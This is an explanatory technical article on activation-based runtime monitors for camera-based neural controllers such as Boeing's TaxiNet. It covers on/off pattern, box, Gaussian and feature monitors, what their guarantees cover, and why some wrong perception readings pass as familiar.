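# Perception errors that activation monitors accept, and their effect on closed-loop safety proofs

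## Camera-based control, runtime monitors and four kinds of input

An activation monitor is a safety check that runs alongside a neural network. The network uses a camera image to estimate a quantity, such as the distance to a painted line. The monitor compares the network's internal activity with the activity recorded on the training images and raises an alarm when the match is poor. Researchers have proposed such monitors for aircraft, cars and robots that steer by camera. Some safety arguments for these machines combine a monitor with a mathematical proof that the machine stays safe as long as the network's error stays below a limit. The monitor is meant to warn when the network stops being reliable. But a network can be badly wrong while its internal activity looks ordinary, so the error can exceed the limit without triggering an alarm.

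### An aircraft that steers by camera

Boeing developed an experimental system, TaxiNet, that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network takes a picture from a camera on the aircraft and estimates the cross-track error, which is the distance in metres between the aircraft and the centre line, and the heading error, which is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the line. As Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) describe in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, a controller uses these two estimates to steer, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes its next picture from the new position. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop. A bad estimate changes the steering and therefore the next picture, so one error can lead to another.

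Several research groups have worked with versions of TaxiNet, and their limits differ. In the study by Păsăreanu and colleagues the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and must never turn more than 35 degrees away from it. Other groups put a simulated aircraft on a runway. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, give the steering rule for a simulated Cessna that rolls at 5 metres per second:

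*u* = tan(−0.74 *p* − 0.44 *h*)

Here *p* is the estimated cross-track error, *h* is the estimated heading error and *u* is the aircraft's turn rate. If both estimates are zero, *u* is zero and the aircraft rolls straight ahead, which is correct on the centre line. If the aircraft is four metres to one side and the network still returns zero for both estimates, the command is the same, because the rule uses no other information about the aircraft's position.

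Nearly everything therefore depends on the network. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, simulated more than 4,000 runs of an early version, starting the aircraft up to 8 metres off the line. The aircraft had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line and then had to stay there. It did so in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When the team reran the failures using the true position instead of the network's estimates, the aircraft met the requirement every time. The best general retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 83%, but some failures remained, for instance where another runway crosses the first.

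### Layers and activations

A neural network computes its estimate in stages called layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a fixed weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation. One common function, the ReLU, keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative sum with zero. For example, if a ReLU neuron has weights 0.5 and −3, the inputs 2 and 1 give a sum of −2, so the activation is 0 and the neuron is off. The inputs 8 and 1 give a sum of 1, so the neuron is on.

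An activation monitor uses the network's activations, which change with every image, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. The network that Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed has 24 layers and uses a variant of the ReLU that gives small negative values where the ReLU gives zero. The three fully connected layers before the output have 100, 50 and 10 neurons, so the last of them represents each picture of the taxiway as a list of ten numbers. A monitor can store these lists, or a summary of them, for the training images and compare each new list with what it has stored.

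### What happens after an alarm

A runtime monitor is any component that checks for errors while a machine is operating and raises an alarm when a check fails. In a simulator, engineers know the aircraft's true position and can subtract it from the network's estimate to get the error. On a real taxiway the true position is unknown, so errors must be detected indirectly. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023), a tutorial on deep neural networks (DNNs), lists ways to do this. A monitor can compare the estimate with a second sensor, check it against physics or other knowledge of the domain, or look for jumps from one image to the next. It can also examine the network's own computation, as activation monitors do.

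In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020), of the avionics company Collins Aerospace, added several monitors to a taxiing network. Three independently estimated the cross-track error, from GPS, from inertial sensors and from conventional image processing. Another checked whether the camera input resembled the training data. Depending on the results, the system issued a NORMAL, SLOW or HALT command. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimate time to recover, which matters because halting on a runway unnecessarily is also a problem.

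A fallback is the safe action taken after an alarm. In the simulations in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023), the aircraft brakes to a stop. (MPC, model predictive control, plans a short way ahead at every step.) Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, also mention a full stop, along with a human operator and a safer controller that needs more computing power. Păsăreanu and colleagues modelled a system that takes another picture after a failed check and aborts only after a set number of failures in a row. In their data, 9,125 of 11,108 images passed the check, so the system would have taken another picture after almost one image in five.

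Whatever the fallback, it waits for the alarm. Without one, a wrong estimate goes to the controller exactly as a correct estimate would.

### Four cases

The monitor can classify an input as familiar or unfamiliar, and the network's output for that input can be right or wrong. All four combinations occur in simulated taxiing.

Rain is the clearest example of an unfamiliar input that leads to a wrong reading. Sinha and colleagues trained a network only on images from clear mornings, then simulated 20 runs in which rain began after 20 seconds. The network's estimates deteriorated immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs. Unfamiliar inputs can also be harmless. Fremont and colleagues drew a tyre mark on the simulated runway but dropped it from their tests because it had a negligible effect on TaxiNet.

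In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) found starting positions from which, on a clear morning, the aircraft steered towards a marking at the side of the runway as if it were the centre line, and went off the edge. The aircraft taxied correctly from the same position when they covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to show. Such positions were rare, and a random search needed 145 simulations on average to find one.

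| Input | Reading | Example | Monitor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | Clear morning, centre line in full view | Silent | Normal taxiing |
| Familiar | Wrong | Clear morning, side marking in place of the centre line | Silent | Accepted error |
| Unfamiliar | Right | Tyre mark on the runway, estimate barely changes | Alarm | False alarm |
| Unfamiliar | Wrong | Rain, after training on clear mornings only | Alarm | Fallback in time |

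The subject of everything that follows is the familiar input with a wrong reading. The monitor accepts it and no fallback begins.

The examples illustrate each case, and their placement in the table is a judgement based on the scene. None of the three groups ran an activation monitor on these images. Sinha and colleagues did use a monitor, but it measured how well a second network could reproduce the camera image. An activation monitor might have flagged the side marking or failed to flag the tyre mark. How often monitors miss errors has to be measured.

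"Wrong" also needs a definition when the output is a distance, because an estimate in metres almost never equals the true value exactly. The network that Păsăreanu and colleagues studied, for example, was off by 1.185 metres on average. Engineers therefore set a tolerance. Sinha and colleagues counted an estimate as reliable if it was within 1.3 metres and 7 degrees of the truth, and otherwise as a fault. In a safety proof, this tolerance becomes the error bound. The choice of tolerance depends partly on the surroundings, since an error that is harmless in the middle of a wide runway can be disastrous near the edge.

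### Why "unlike the training data" does not mean "wrong"

Much of the research on monitors has aimed at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the network's training data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) use two sets to argue that this is the wrong target.

Let *f*(*x*) be the network's output for an input *x*, and let Ω(*x*) be the ground truth. The model scope is the set of inputs on which the network is correct:

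*D*<sub>f</sub> = { *x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*) }

The in-distribution set, *D*<sub>ID</sub>, contains every input that comes from the same distribution as the training data. All other inputs are out-of-distribution. *D*<sub>ID</sub> and *D*<sub>f</sub> overlap heavily, because networks usually do well on data like their training data, but neither set contains the other. An input in *D*<sub>ID</sub> but outside *D*<sub>f</sub> is an in-distribution error. An input in *D*<sub>f</sub> but outside *D*<sub>ID</sub> is a case of successful generalisation, such as a correct reading on a kind of runway that was absent from the training images.

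The two sets differ because *D*<sub>ID</sub> depends only on the data, while *D*<sub>f</sub> also depends on the particular network. A second network with other weights will make different mistakes on the same images, so even an exact description of the training data cannot identify the inputs on which a given network fails. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would accept every in-distribution error, because those inputs do resemble the training data. One image classifier that Guérin and colleagues used even misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images on which it had trained.

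*D*<sub>ID</sub> is also hard to define precisely. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs step by step, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. We can only decide by convention at which step the photographs left the distribution. It is usually much easier to tell whether the classifier gave the correct class for a particular photograph, at least for someone who has the label.

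An activation monitor tests whether the activations are close to those from training, so it tests neither property directly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish this from whether the input comes from a different distribution. A classifier that has learned only to separate cats from dogs may produce ordinary activations for an aeroplane if the aeroplane shares the few features that separate the two animals. So "familiar" describes the activations, "in-distribution" describes where the input came from, and "correct" describes the output.

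In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note that strange activations may come from a strange image or from faulty processing of a normal one, and that the monitor cannot distinguish the two. They therefore recommend that researchers judge any monitor that uses a network's internal values by the errors it catches. This is surely the right test for a safety argument, because the controller acts on the estimate regardless of where the image came from.

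### Counting misses and false alarms

Suppose a camera takes 1,000 pictures and the network misreads 100 of them. The monitor raises 90 alarms, 60 on wrong readings and 30 on correct ones. Those 30 are false alarms. The 40 wrong readings that raised no alarm are called misses, or accepted errors.

Recall is the share of errors that the monitor flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of alarms that are errors, here 60 out of 90, or about 67%. Either figure alone can mislead. A monitor that raised an alarm on every picture would have 100% recall, but its constant alarms would keep the aircraft from moving.

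In the same count, the monitor accepts 910 pictures, and 40 of them (4.4%) have a wrong reading, compared with 10% of all pictures before the check. The probability of an error is therefore a little more than half lower when the monitor raises no alarm, which is useful but far from a guarantee that the error is small.

Published figures use different denominators. Dario and colleagues divide by all the images, so the 40 misses would appear as a "residual hazard" of 0.04. Sinha and colleagues count whole runs instead of images, and a run is a miss if the error exceeds the tolerance before any alarm. Counting runs suits a moving aircraft better because successive images look alike and errors tend to come in sequences.

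### What a high score shows

Many networks attach a score to each answer, and people call a network confident when the score is high. In a classifier, the last layer produces one number per class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If *x*<sub>i</sub> is the number for class *i*, the score of that class is e<sup>*x*<sub>i</sub></sup> divided by the sum of e<sup>*x*<sub>j</sub></sup> over all classes *j*. For the outputs 6, 1 and 1, the first class scores about 0.99.

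The score measures how far one class is ahead of the others. The scores add up to 1 even if none of the classes fits. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It classified around 4,000 of them as digits with a score between 0.95 and 1. Rescaling the network's outputs also changes the score. For example, dividing the outputs 6, 1 and 1 by three before the softmax keeps the first class in the lead but lowers its score from 0.99 to about 0.73, with no new information about the picture. A confident error is a wrong output with a high score, so a threshold on the score will accept it.

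TaxiNet returns a distance and an angle with no class scores, which is one reason Păsăreanu and colleagues could not use an off-the-shelf confidence check. If it estimates a cross-track error of zero, the controller receives the same number whether the aircraft is on the centre line or four metres away from it.

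## How activation monitors decide that an input is familiar

Many later activation monitors build on two designs, from 2018 and 2019. One records which neurons were on and which were off for the training images, and the other records the range of values each neuron took.

### On/off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, designed a monitor for classifiers with ReLU layers. It records 1 for a neuron with a positive activation and 0 for a neuron with zero activation. The size of a positive activation is ignored, so three neurons with activations 0, 0 and 2.7 have the same pattern, 001, as three with activations 0, 0 and 0.1. The monitor reads a layer close to the output, where neurons tend to respond more to larger structures in the picture than to single edges or colours.

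Engineers build the monitor after training, when the weights no longer change:

1. Run every training image through the network and set aside the images that it misclassifies.
2. For each remaining image, note the pattern of the monitored layer and add it to the set for that image's class. A classifier for ten digits ends up with ten sets.
3. Enlarge each set with every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ positions. The number of positions in which two patterns differ is their Hamming distance.
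4. In operation, take the class that the network predicts for a new image and look for the image's pattern in the set for that class. If the pattern is missing, raise an alarm.

The monitor searches the set of activation patterns for the predicted class. In one example from the paper, a network classifies a scooter as a car. The monitor looks for the scooter's pattern among the patterns of training cars, does not find it and raises an alarm. If the scooter had activated the same neurons as one of those cars, the monitor would not have raised an alarm.

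For example, suppose that a layer has three neurons and that the set for some class contains only the pattern 001. At γ = 1 the enlarged set also contains 101, 011 and 000, each of which differs from 001 in one position, so the monitor accepts four of the eight possible patterns. At γ = 2 it accepts every pattern except 110, and at γ = 3 it accepts all eight and can never raise an alarm.

Real sets are too large to store as lists. Cheng and colleagues keep them in a binary decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that goes through the neurons one at a time, branches according to whether each is on or off, and merges branches that continue in the same way. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the set contains. Enlarging the set also takes little computation with the diagram. An operation called existential quantification removes the condition on one neuron, so that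 neuron can be either on or off. Removing the condition on the first neuron turns 001 into 001 and 101. Doing the same for the second and third neurons, each time starting from 001, and combining the results gives the four patterns above. Repeating this on all four patterns gives the set for γ = 2.

For handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the team monitored a layer of 40 neurons. At γ = 2, each stored pattern admits 821 patterns: itself, 40 that differ in one position and 780 that differ in two. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit, so the set for one digit can hold at most about 4.9 million patterns, or roughly one in 220,000 of the 2<sup>40</sup> possible patterns. Yet 99.4% of the validation images, which are labelled images kept out of training, had patterns inside the sets. Pictures of digits evidently produce only a small part of the possible patterns, so a set containing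 a tiny fraction of them can still accept nearly every input the network receives.

The choice of γ is a compromise between false alarms and missed errors. With γ = 0, the monitor raised an alarm on 7.66% of the validation digits, but the network misread only 1.19% of them, so most of the alarms were false. Cheng and colleagues therefore increase γ step by step on validation images until an unfamiliar pattern is a reasonably good sign of an error. Each increase can only remove alarms, and it removes them from misread digits as well as from correctly read ones.

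Decision diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, the team monitors only the neurons that most influence the predicted class, measured by how much the class's score changes when a neuron's activation changes slightly. In the layer just before the output, this is usually the weight that connects the neuron to the class. For a traffic-sign classifier, they monitored only the stop-sign class, using a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons. The other 63 could be on or off without affecting the monitor. A later version, which the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes, stores the patterns as plain arrays instead of a diagram and compares a new pattern with all of them in parallel on a graphics processor.

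### Boxes of activation values

The monitor in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) keeps the activation values themselves, which also lets it work with activation functions other than ReLU. It is designed to detect novel inputs, which are pictures of something outside the classes in the training data. For example, a network trained on the digits 0 to 5 has to answer with one of those six digits even when the picture shows a 9.

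The algorithm builds boxes, like patterns, from the training images that the network classifies correctly. For each class, it groups similar activations of the monitored layer into clusters. It then draws the tightest box around each cluster, using the smallest and largest value of every neuron in that cluster. The monitor accepts a new image if its activations lie inside at least one box of the predicted class.

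The paper works through an example with a layer of two neurons and two classes, A and B. Four training images of class A give the activations (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). Five images of class B give (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). With one cluster per class, the box for A runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. The box for B runs from 0 to 0.04 and from 0.27 to 0.39.

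Suppose the network assigns a new image to class B. If its activations are (0.03, 0.35), they are inside the box and the monitor accepts the image. If they are (0.05, 0.35), the first value is 0.01 too high and the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor also raises an alarm for (0.40, 0.48), even though a training image produced these values, because that image belonged to class A. Because the box limits each neuron separately, the monitor treats its corner, (0.04, 0.39), as familiar even though no training image combined those two values.

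Clustering reduces this empty space. If the activations of a class form two distant groups, two boxes leave out most of the gap that a single box would have to span. Henzinger and colleagues use the standard *k*-means algorithm and add clusters until another one improves the fit by less than a chosen threshold. The monitor can also watch several layers and accept an image only if every layer accepts it. If the monitor raises too many false alarms, engineers can enlarge all the boxes by some percentage, much as they would increase γ.

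Boxes take little memory and are quick to build and check. A box for a layer of 40 neurons takes 80 numbers to store, regardless of how many training images it encloses. On MNIST, the team built boxes for four layers in 8 seconds and checked 10,000 images in 2 seconds. The pattern monitor took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check the images for a single layer, and building it for the 84-neuron layer of the traffic-sign network used up the computer's 8 gigabytes of memory. Henzinger and colleagues also tried octagons, which are boxes with added diagonal limits on every pair of neurons and so contain less empty space. Octagons in one layer took 121 seconds, detected fewer novel digits than boxes in four layers and raised more false alarms.

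### Boxes around mistakes

Both designs discard the training images that the network misclassifies. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) also draws boxes around the activations from those images. Its monitor accepts an image if the activations lie in a box from correct classifications and in no box from incorrect ones. It returns "uncertainty" if they lie in both kinds of box, and otherwise rejects the image.

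Their worked example again has two neurons. Four images that the network correctly assigned to class 1 produced the values (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71). Two images of class 2 that the network mistook for class 1 produced (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381). A single box around the four correct images would contain both mistakes, so a monitor with only that box would accept them. If the monitor also had a box around the mistakes, it would return "uncertainty" for them. Wu and colleagues instead split the correct images into two clusters, each with its own box. Both mistakes fall between the two boxes, so the monitor rejects them.

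Wu and colleagues measure how much empty space clustering removes by dividing the single large box into equal cells, a division they call the box's resolution, and counting the cells that the smaller boxes touch. In one example with five data points, the large box has 25 cells and the boxes around two clusters touch seven of them, so the coverage is 0.28. Coverage can be too low, because a box around a single training image contains only that image's activations, and a monitor made of such boxes would reject almost all new inputs.

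The boxes around mistakes are built from the network's errors on its training data, and a well-trained network makes few of them. The digit classifier in this study classified 99.76% of its 60,000 training images correctly, leaving about 144 errors across ten classes. The extra boxes don't help the monitor detect an error unlike any of these.

### Margins for small changes in the input

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes the opposite problem, false alarms, on a laboratory race track. Slight changes in the light during the day could push a neuron past its recorded limits, so the monitor raised alarms when nothing unusual was happening. Cheng considers even a 1% false-alarm rate too high for automated driving.

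To solve this, the algorithm records a range for each monitored neuron on each training image instead of a single value. An engineer chooses a margin Δ, and the algorithm calculates how low and how high each monitored neuron could go if every number in the input changed by at most Δ. It carries intervals through the network layer by layer and errs on the side of intervals that are too wide. A box monitor encloses all these ranges. In a pattern monitor, a neuron counts as on if its whole range is above the threshold and as off if none of it is. If the range crosses the threshold, the monitor accepts both states. For four neurons, the entry 1−−0 stands for four patterns. The engineer can also apply the margin to the values of a later layer instead of to the pixels.

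With these margins, false alarms on the track fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. Cheng also found monitors that raised no false alarms, but some of them raised hardly any true alarms either.

The network on the race track produced waypoints, the positions through which the vehicle should steer, so there was no predicted class to select a set of patterns or a box. Cheng's version of the algorithm keeps one record for the entire training set. TaxiNet has no classes either, so the same would apply to it. Unless engineers divide its estimates into ranges and treat these as classes, the monitor would compare an image taken four metres from the centre line with all the training images, including those taken on the line.

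### Gaussian monitors

A box is sensitive to extremes, since one odd training image can stretch it. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, describe each neuron by its average value μ for a class and its standard deviation σ, which measures the spread around the average. The normal range for the neuron is

[μ − *k*σ, μ + *k*σ]

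with *k* close to 2. If the values follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, about 95% of them fall in this range.

The monitor counts how many neurons are inside their ranges and raises an alarm if the count falls below a threshold. Requiring every neuron to be in range would cause too many false alarms. If 40 neurons were each in range 95% of the time, independently of one another, all 40 would be in range for only about 13% of ordinary images. Real neurons do not vary independently, and their values are only roughly Gaussian, as the histograms in the paper show. Cheng and colleagues recommend Chebyshev's inequality in their tutorial because it holds for any distribution, but for *k* = 2 it guarantees only that at least 75% of the values lie in the range.

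The paper also tested which layer is best to monitor. On MNIST, monitoring the fifth of eight layers detected 44.6% of digits from classes absent from training, monitoring the eighth detected 73.5%, and combining the last four detected 80.0%. This supports monitoring layers near the output.

The Gaussian monitor treats each neuron separately, so it has trouble with values that form groups. In the example of Wu and colleagues, the first neuron's values for correct class 1 images are 0.078, 0.222, 0.69 and 0.79. Their average is 0.445, so the normal range would be centred on a value that is not close to any of the four. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, avoid this by first clustering the activations, as the box monitor does, and then fitting a range for each neuron within each cluster. They set the threshold so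 that 90% of correctly classified in-distribution inputs raise no alarm, and accept false alarms on the other 10%.

### Graded scores and learned features

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the box monitor's yes-or-no answer with a score. One version counts how many limits the activations exceed, and another adds up how far they exceed them. In the example of Henzinger and colleagues, the box for class B has upper limits of 0.04 and 0.39. Activations of (0.05, 0.45) exceed these limits by 0.01 and 0.06, so the first version gives a score of 2 and the second gives 0.07. If a class has several boxes, the lowest score applies. Engineers can choose the score at which the alarm sounds.

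Yahiaoui and colleagues also include convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the picture. For each filter, the monitor stores three numbers: the share of positions at which the filter is on, its lowest value and its highest value. Separate limits for every position would cause alarms whenever an object moved a little to the side. The monitor also uses many more boxes. The number of clusters for each class is the square root of the number of training images in that class, so a class with 5,000 images gets 70.

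The team measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Random guessing would give 50%. For a classifier that sorts small photographs into 100 classes, adding activations from the last two convolutional layers raised the AUROC from 83.5% to 88.0% on very different images, such as digits and textures, which were already easier to detect. On other everyday photographs, which resemble the training data much more closely, the AUROC fell from 79.6% to 77.5%.

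Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) return to on/off patterns in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, but apply them to features instead of neurons. Their network finds the corners of a runway in a picture taken from an approaching aircraft. It divides the picture into 256 patches and represents each one by 384 numbers. A single number rarely corresponds to anything recognisable, so the team used an algorithm that learns 512 "atoms", or directions in this 384-dimensional space, and describes each patch as a combination of a few of them. Some atoms respond to the runway's structure, such as its edges and markings, and others to haze, lighting or colour.

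The monitor uses the on/off states of 34 atoms to calculate whether the network has found enough of the features it needs. About 78% of these atoms relate to the structure of the scene. On an artificial test set, the monitor's AUROC was 0.96. This method comes closer to testing the network's reading than a comparison with recorded ranges does, because an image can meet all the operating conditions while the network fails to pick out the runway. But the network can find the edges and markings and still put a corner in the wrong place.

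Valentin and colleagues call an image "out-of-model-scope" when the network finds too few of these features. Dario and colleagues use the term for any anomaly in a network's internal states or outputs, so it would cover every alarm from the monitors described here. Both uses differ from that of Guérin and colleagues, who defined model scope as the set of inputs on which the network is correct.

### What the guarantees cover

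Pattern and box monitors never raise an alarm on an image used to build them, because the stored set contains that image's activations. Henzinger and colleagues state this guarantee as their first proposition. It does not cover training images that the network misclassified, because the algorithm left those out. It also does not cover Gaussian monitors, which reject even a training image if too many neuron activations fall outside their normal ranges.

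When a pattern or box monitor raises an alarm, the activations always lie outside the stored set. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka call this a "sure guarantee" and expect it to make certification easier, because statistical methods can offer only probabilities. For their monitor, an alarm means that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class had a pattern within Hamming distance γ of the new image's pattern, but the network may still have classified the new image correctly.

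An alarm from a box monitor does prove an error if the monitor's stored set of boxes has also converged. Henzinger and colleagues call this set an abstraction, and say it has converged if no further input from any of the known classes would enlarge it. Suppose the boxes have converged and the network classifies a new image correctly. Adding the image to the monitor's training data would not enlarge them, so the image's activations must already be inside, and the monitor accepts it. Therefore, if the monitor rejects an image, the network misclassified it.

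The condition is very demanding because it covers every possible input of the known classes, and no finite collection of images can show that the next one will not enlarge a box. Henzinger and colleagues simulated convergence by adding the test images of the known classes to the monitor's training data and then testing on the same images. The false alarms disappeared, as follows from the first proposition. The traffic-sign data had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for the boxes to approach convergence, so the team enlarged the boxes by 10%. Adding images or margins to bring a monitor closer to convergence can only increase the number of inputs it accepts.

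None of the guarantees in this section implies that an accepted reading is correct. A monitor whose boxes extend without limit in every direction satisfies all of them. It accepts every image used to build it, it has converged because nothing can enlarge its boxes, and it raises no unfounded alarms because it never raises an alarm. It also accepts every error the network makes. Real boxes are much smaller, but the propositions put no limit on the errors inside them, so how many errors a real monitor catches has to be measured experimentally.

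Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that "when a point lies inside the boundaries of the abstraction, we cannot conclude" that it belongs to the same class as the inputs that the box encloses. They suggest running a different kind of detector in parallel for novel inputs that land inside a box. If the monitor accepts a wrong classification, they regard the boxes as too coarse and recommend finer clusters.

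The guarantee for Cheng's monitor with margins can work against detecting errors. Cheng proved that if the monitor raises an alarm, no training input lies within Δ of the new input. The monitor therefore never raises an alarm on an input within Δ of a training image, even when the difference between the two is enough to spoil a waypoint.

Boxes can support a stronger claim about the network's output. In a method explained in the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, engineers define a set of unsafe outputs and check mathematically whether any activations inside the box could lead the remaining layers to produce one. If none could, every input that the monitor accepts has an output outside the unsafe set. For a taxiing aircraft, such a proof might establish that the estimated cross-track error stays between −10 and 10 metres whenever the monitor raises no alarm. The proof limits the estimate but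 not the perception error, because it is based on the box and the layers after it, not on the scene in front of the camera.

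## Why a wrong reading can look familiar

### Empty space inside the stored set

A box monitor can accept combinations of activations that no training image produced. In the two-neuron example from Henzinger and colleagues, the box for class A runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. Suppose the network assigns a new image to class A with the activations (0.31, 0.505). The monitor accepts the image because both values are in range, but the point lies in an empty corner of the box. The only training image with a first value near 0.31 was (0.30, 0.45), and its second value was the lowest among the four training images, while the new image's is close to the highest.

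The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues illustrates the problem with two neurons that rise and fall together. Suppose that their correlation is 0.95, and that an image puts the first neuron 1.5 standard deviations above its average and the second 1.5 below. Each value is ordinary for its neuron, but the combination is extremely unusual. The Mahalanobis distance *d* takes the correlation into account:

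*d*<sup>2</sup> = (*v* − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*v* − μ)

Here *v* is the list of activations, μ is the list of averages, and the matrix Σ describes how the neurons vary together. For this image, *d* is about 9.5. If both neurons were 1.5 standard deviations above average, *d* would be only 1.5.

The share of the box that the training activations leave empty grows quickly with the number of neurons. If the activations filled a ball that just touched the sides of the box, they would take up 79% of it with two neurons but only 0.25% with ten, the size of the last layer before the output in the taxiing network that Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed. Real activations don't fill a ball, and real images never reach most of the empty space, so these percentages don't predict how many errors a box accepts.

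On/off patterns also don't record how strongly a neuron fires. Suppose a network chooses class A if the first of two neurons has the larger activation, and class B if the second does. Images of A give activations such as (2, 1), and images of B give activations such as (1, 2). Both neurons are on in each case, so the monitor stores the pattern 11 for both classes. It will then accept every image that turns both neurons on, whichever class the network chooses.

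### Comparison with the predicted class

When a network misreads an image, the monitor checks the image's activations against the set for the wrong class. The activations in the monitored layer often resemble those of that class, because the network bases its prediction on them.

Suppose the network in the two-neuron example outputs class A when the activations sum to more than 0.6, and class B otherwise. The training images of A have sums from 0.75 to 1.00, and those of B from 0.27 to 0.39. If the network misclassifies an image of B as A, the sum must be above 0.6, which is closer to the sums for A's training images than to those for B's. If the activations are (0.22, 0.42), they fall in the gap between the two boxes and the monitor raises an alarm. If they are (0.40, 0.48), they exactly match those of a training image of A and the monitor accepts the image. Checking against the box for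 class B would expose both errors, but selecting that box requires already knowing the right class. Searching the boxes of all classes would not expose the second error, since the activations would still be inside the box for A.

Checking activations against the box of the predicted class catches some errors. When Henzinger and colleagues plotted the activations of digits absent from training, a few fell inside the box of a known class. The monitor still rejects such a digit if the network assigns it to a different class. Such disagreements should be less common in layers close to the output, because the activations there largely determine the class.

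*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) used a vision-language model (VLM), which relates pictures to text, to check whether images given to a trained classifier met conditions associated with each class. When an attacker altered images so that the classifier misread them as trucks, the images met most of the relevant conditions for trucks. Accidental errors may resemble the wrong class less closely than errors caused by an attack.

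### Information that the network discards

A neural network loses information as it computes. The ReLU neuron with weights 0.5 and −3 from the first section is off for both the input pair (2, 1) and the input pair (4, 2), so later layers cannot use it to tell the two cases apart. If every neuron in a layer has the same activation for two different scenes, a monitor on that layer cannot distinguish them.

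The consequence for errors follows from a short proof. Let *h*(*x*) be the activations of the monitored layer for an input *x*. Suppose the remaining layers, *g*, depend only on these activations, so the network's output is *f*(*x*) = *g*(*h*(*x*)). Take two inputs *x* and *x*′ with different ground truths, Ω(*x*) ≠ Ω(*x*′), but identical activations, *h*(*x*) = *h*(*x*′).

1. The outputs are the same, because *f*(*x*) = *g*(*h*(*x*)) = *g*(*h*(*x*′)) = *f*(*x*′).
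2. The monitor uses only the activations and the output, so it gives both inputs the same verdict.
3. One output cannot equal two different ground truths, so the network is wrong on at least one of the inputs.
4. If the monitor accepts the inputs, it therefore accepts at least one error.

If the monitor rejects both inputs and the network was right about one of them, that alarm is false.

When the network estimates a distance, the proof also gives a minimum size for the error. If the activations are the same when an aircraft is on the centre line and when it is four metres away from the line, the network gives the same estimate in both positions. That estimate must be off by at least two metres in one of them, which exceeds the 1.3-metre tolerance that Sinha and colleagues used.

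Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, constructed pairs of this kind for trained classifiers. They built a network that uses only some of its final numbers as class scores and can run backwards, from all of those numbers to a picture. The team combined the class scores of one picture with the unused numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The new picture looked like the second but had exactly the class scores of the first. This worked for handwritten digits and for photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The network misclassified 29.5% of ImageNet's validation photographs, about as many as standard networks of the time. An ordinary network cannot run backwards, so for one of these the team searched for matching pictures by making small adjustments and got nearly equal scores.

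Jacobsen and colleagues call this excessive invariance, meaning that the output stays the same when something relevant to the task changes. They attribute it partly to cross-entropy, the usual training objective, which rewards a high score for the right class. Once a few features are enough to predict the class, representing the others does not improve the objective.

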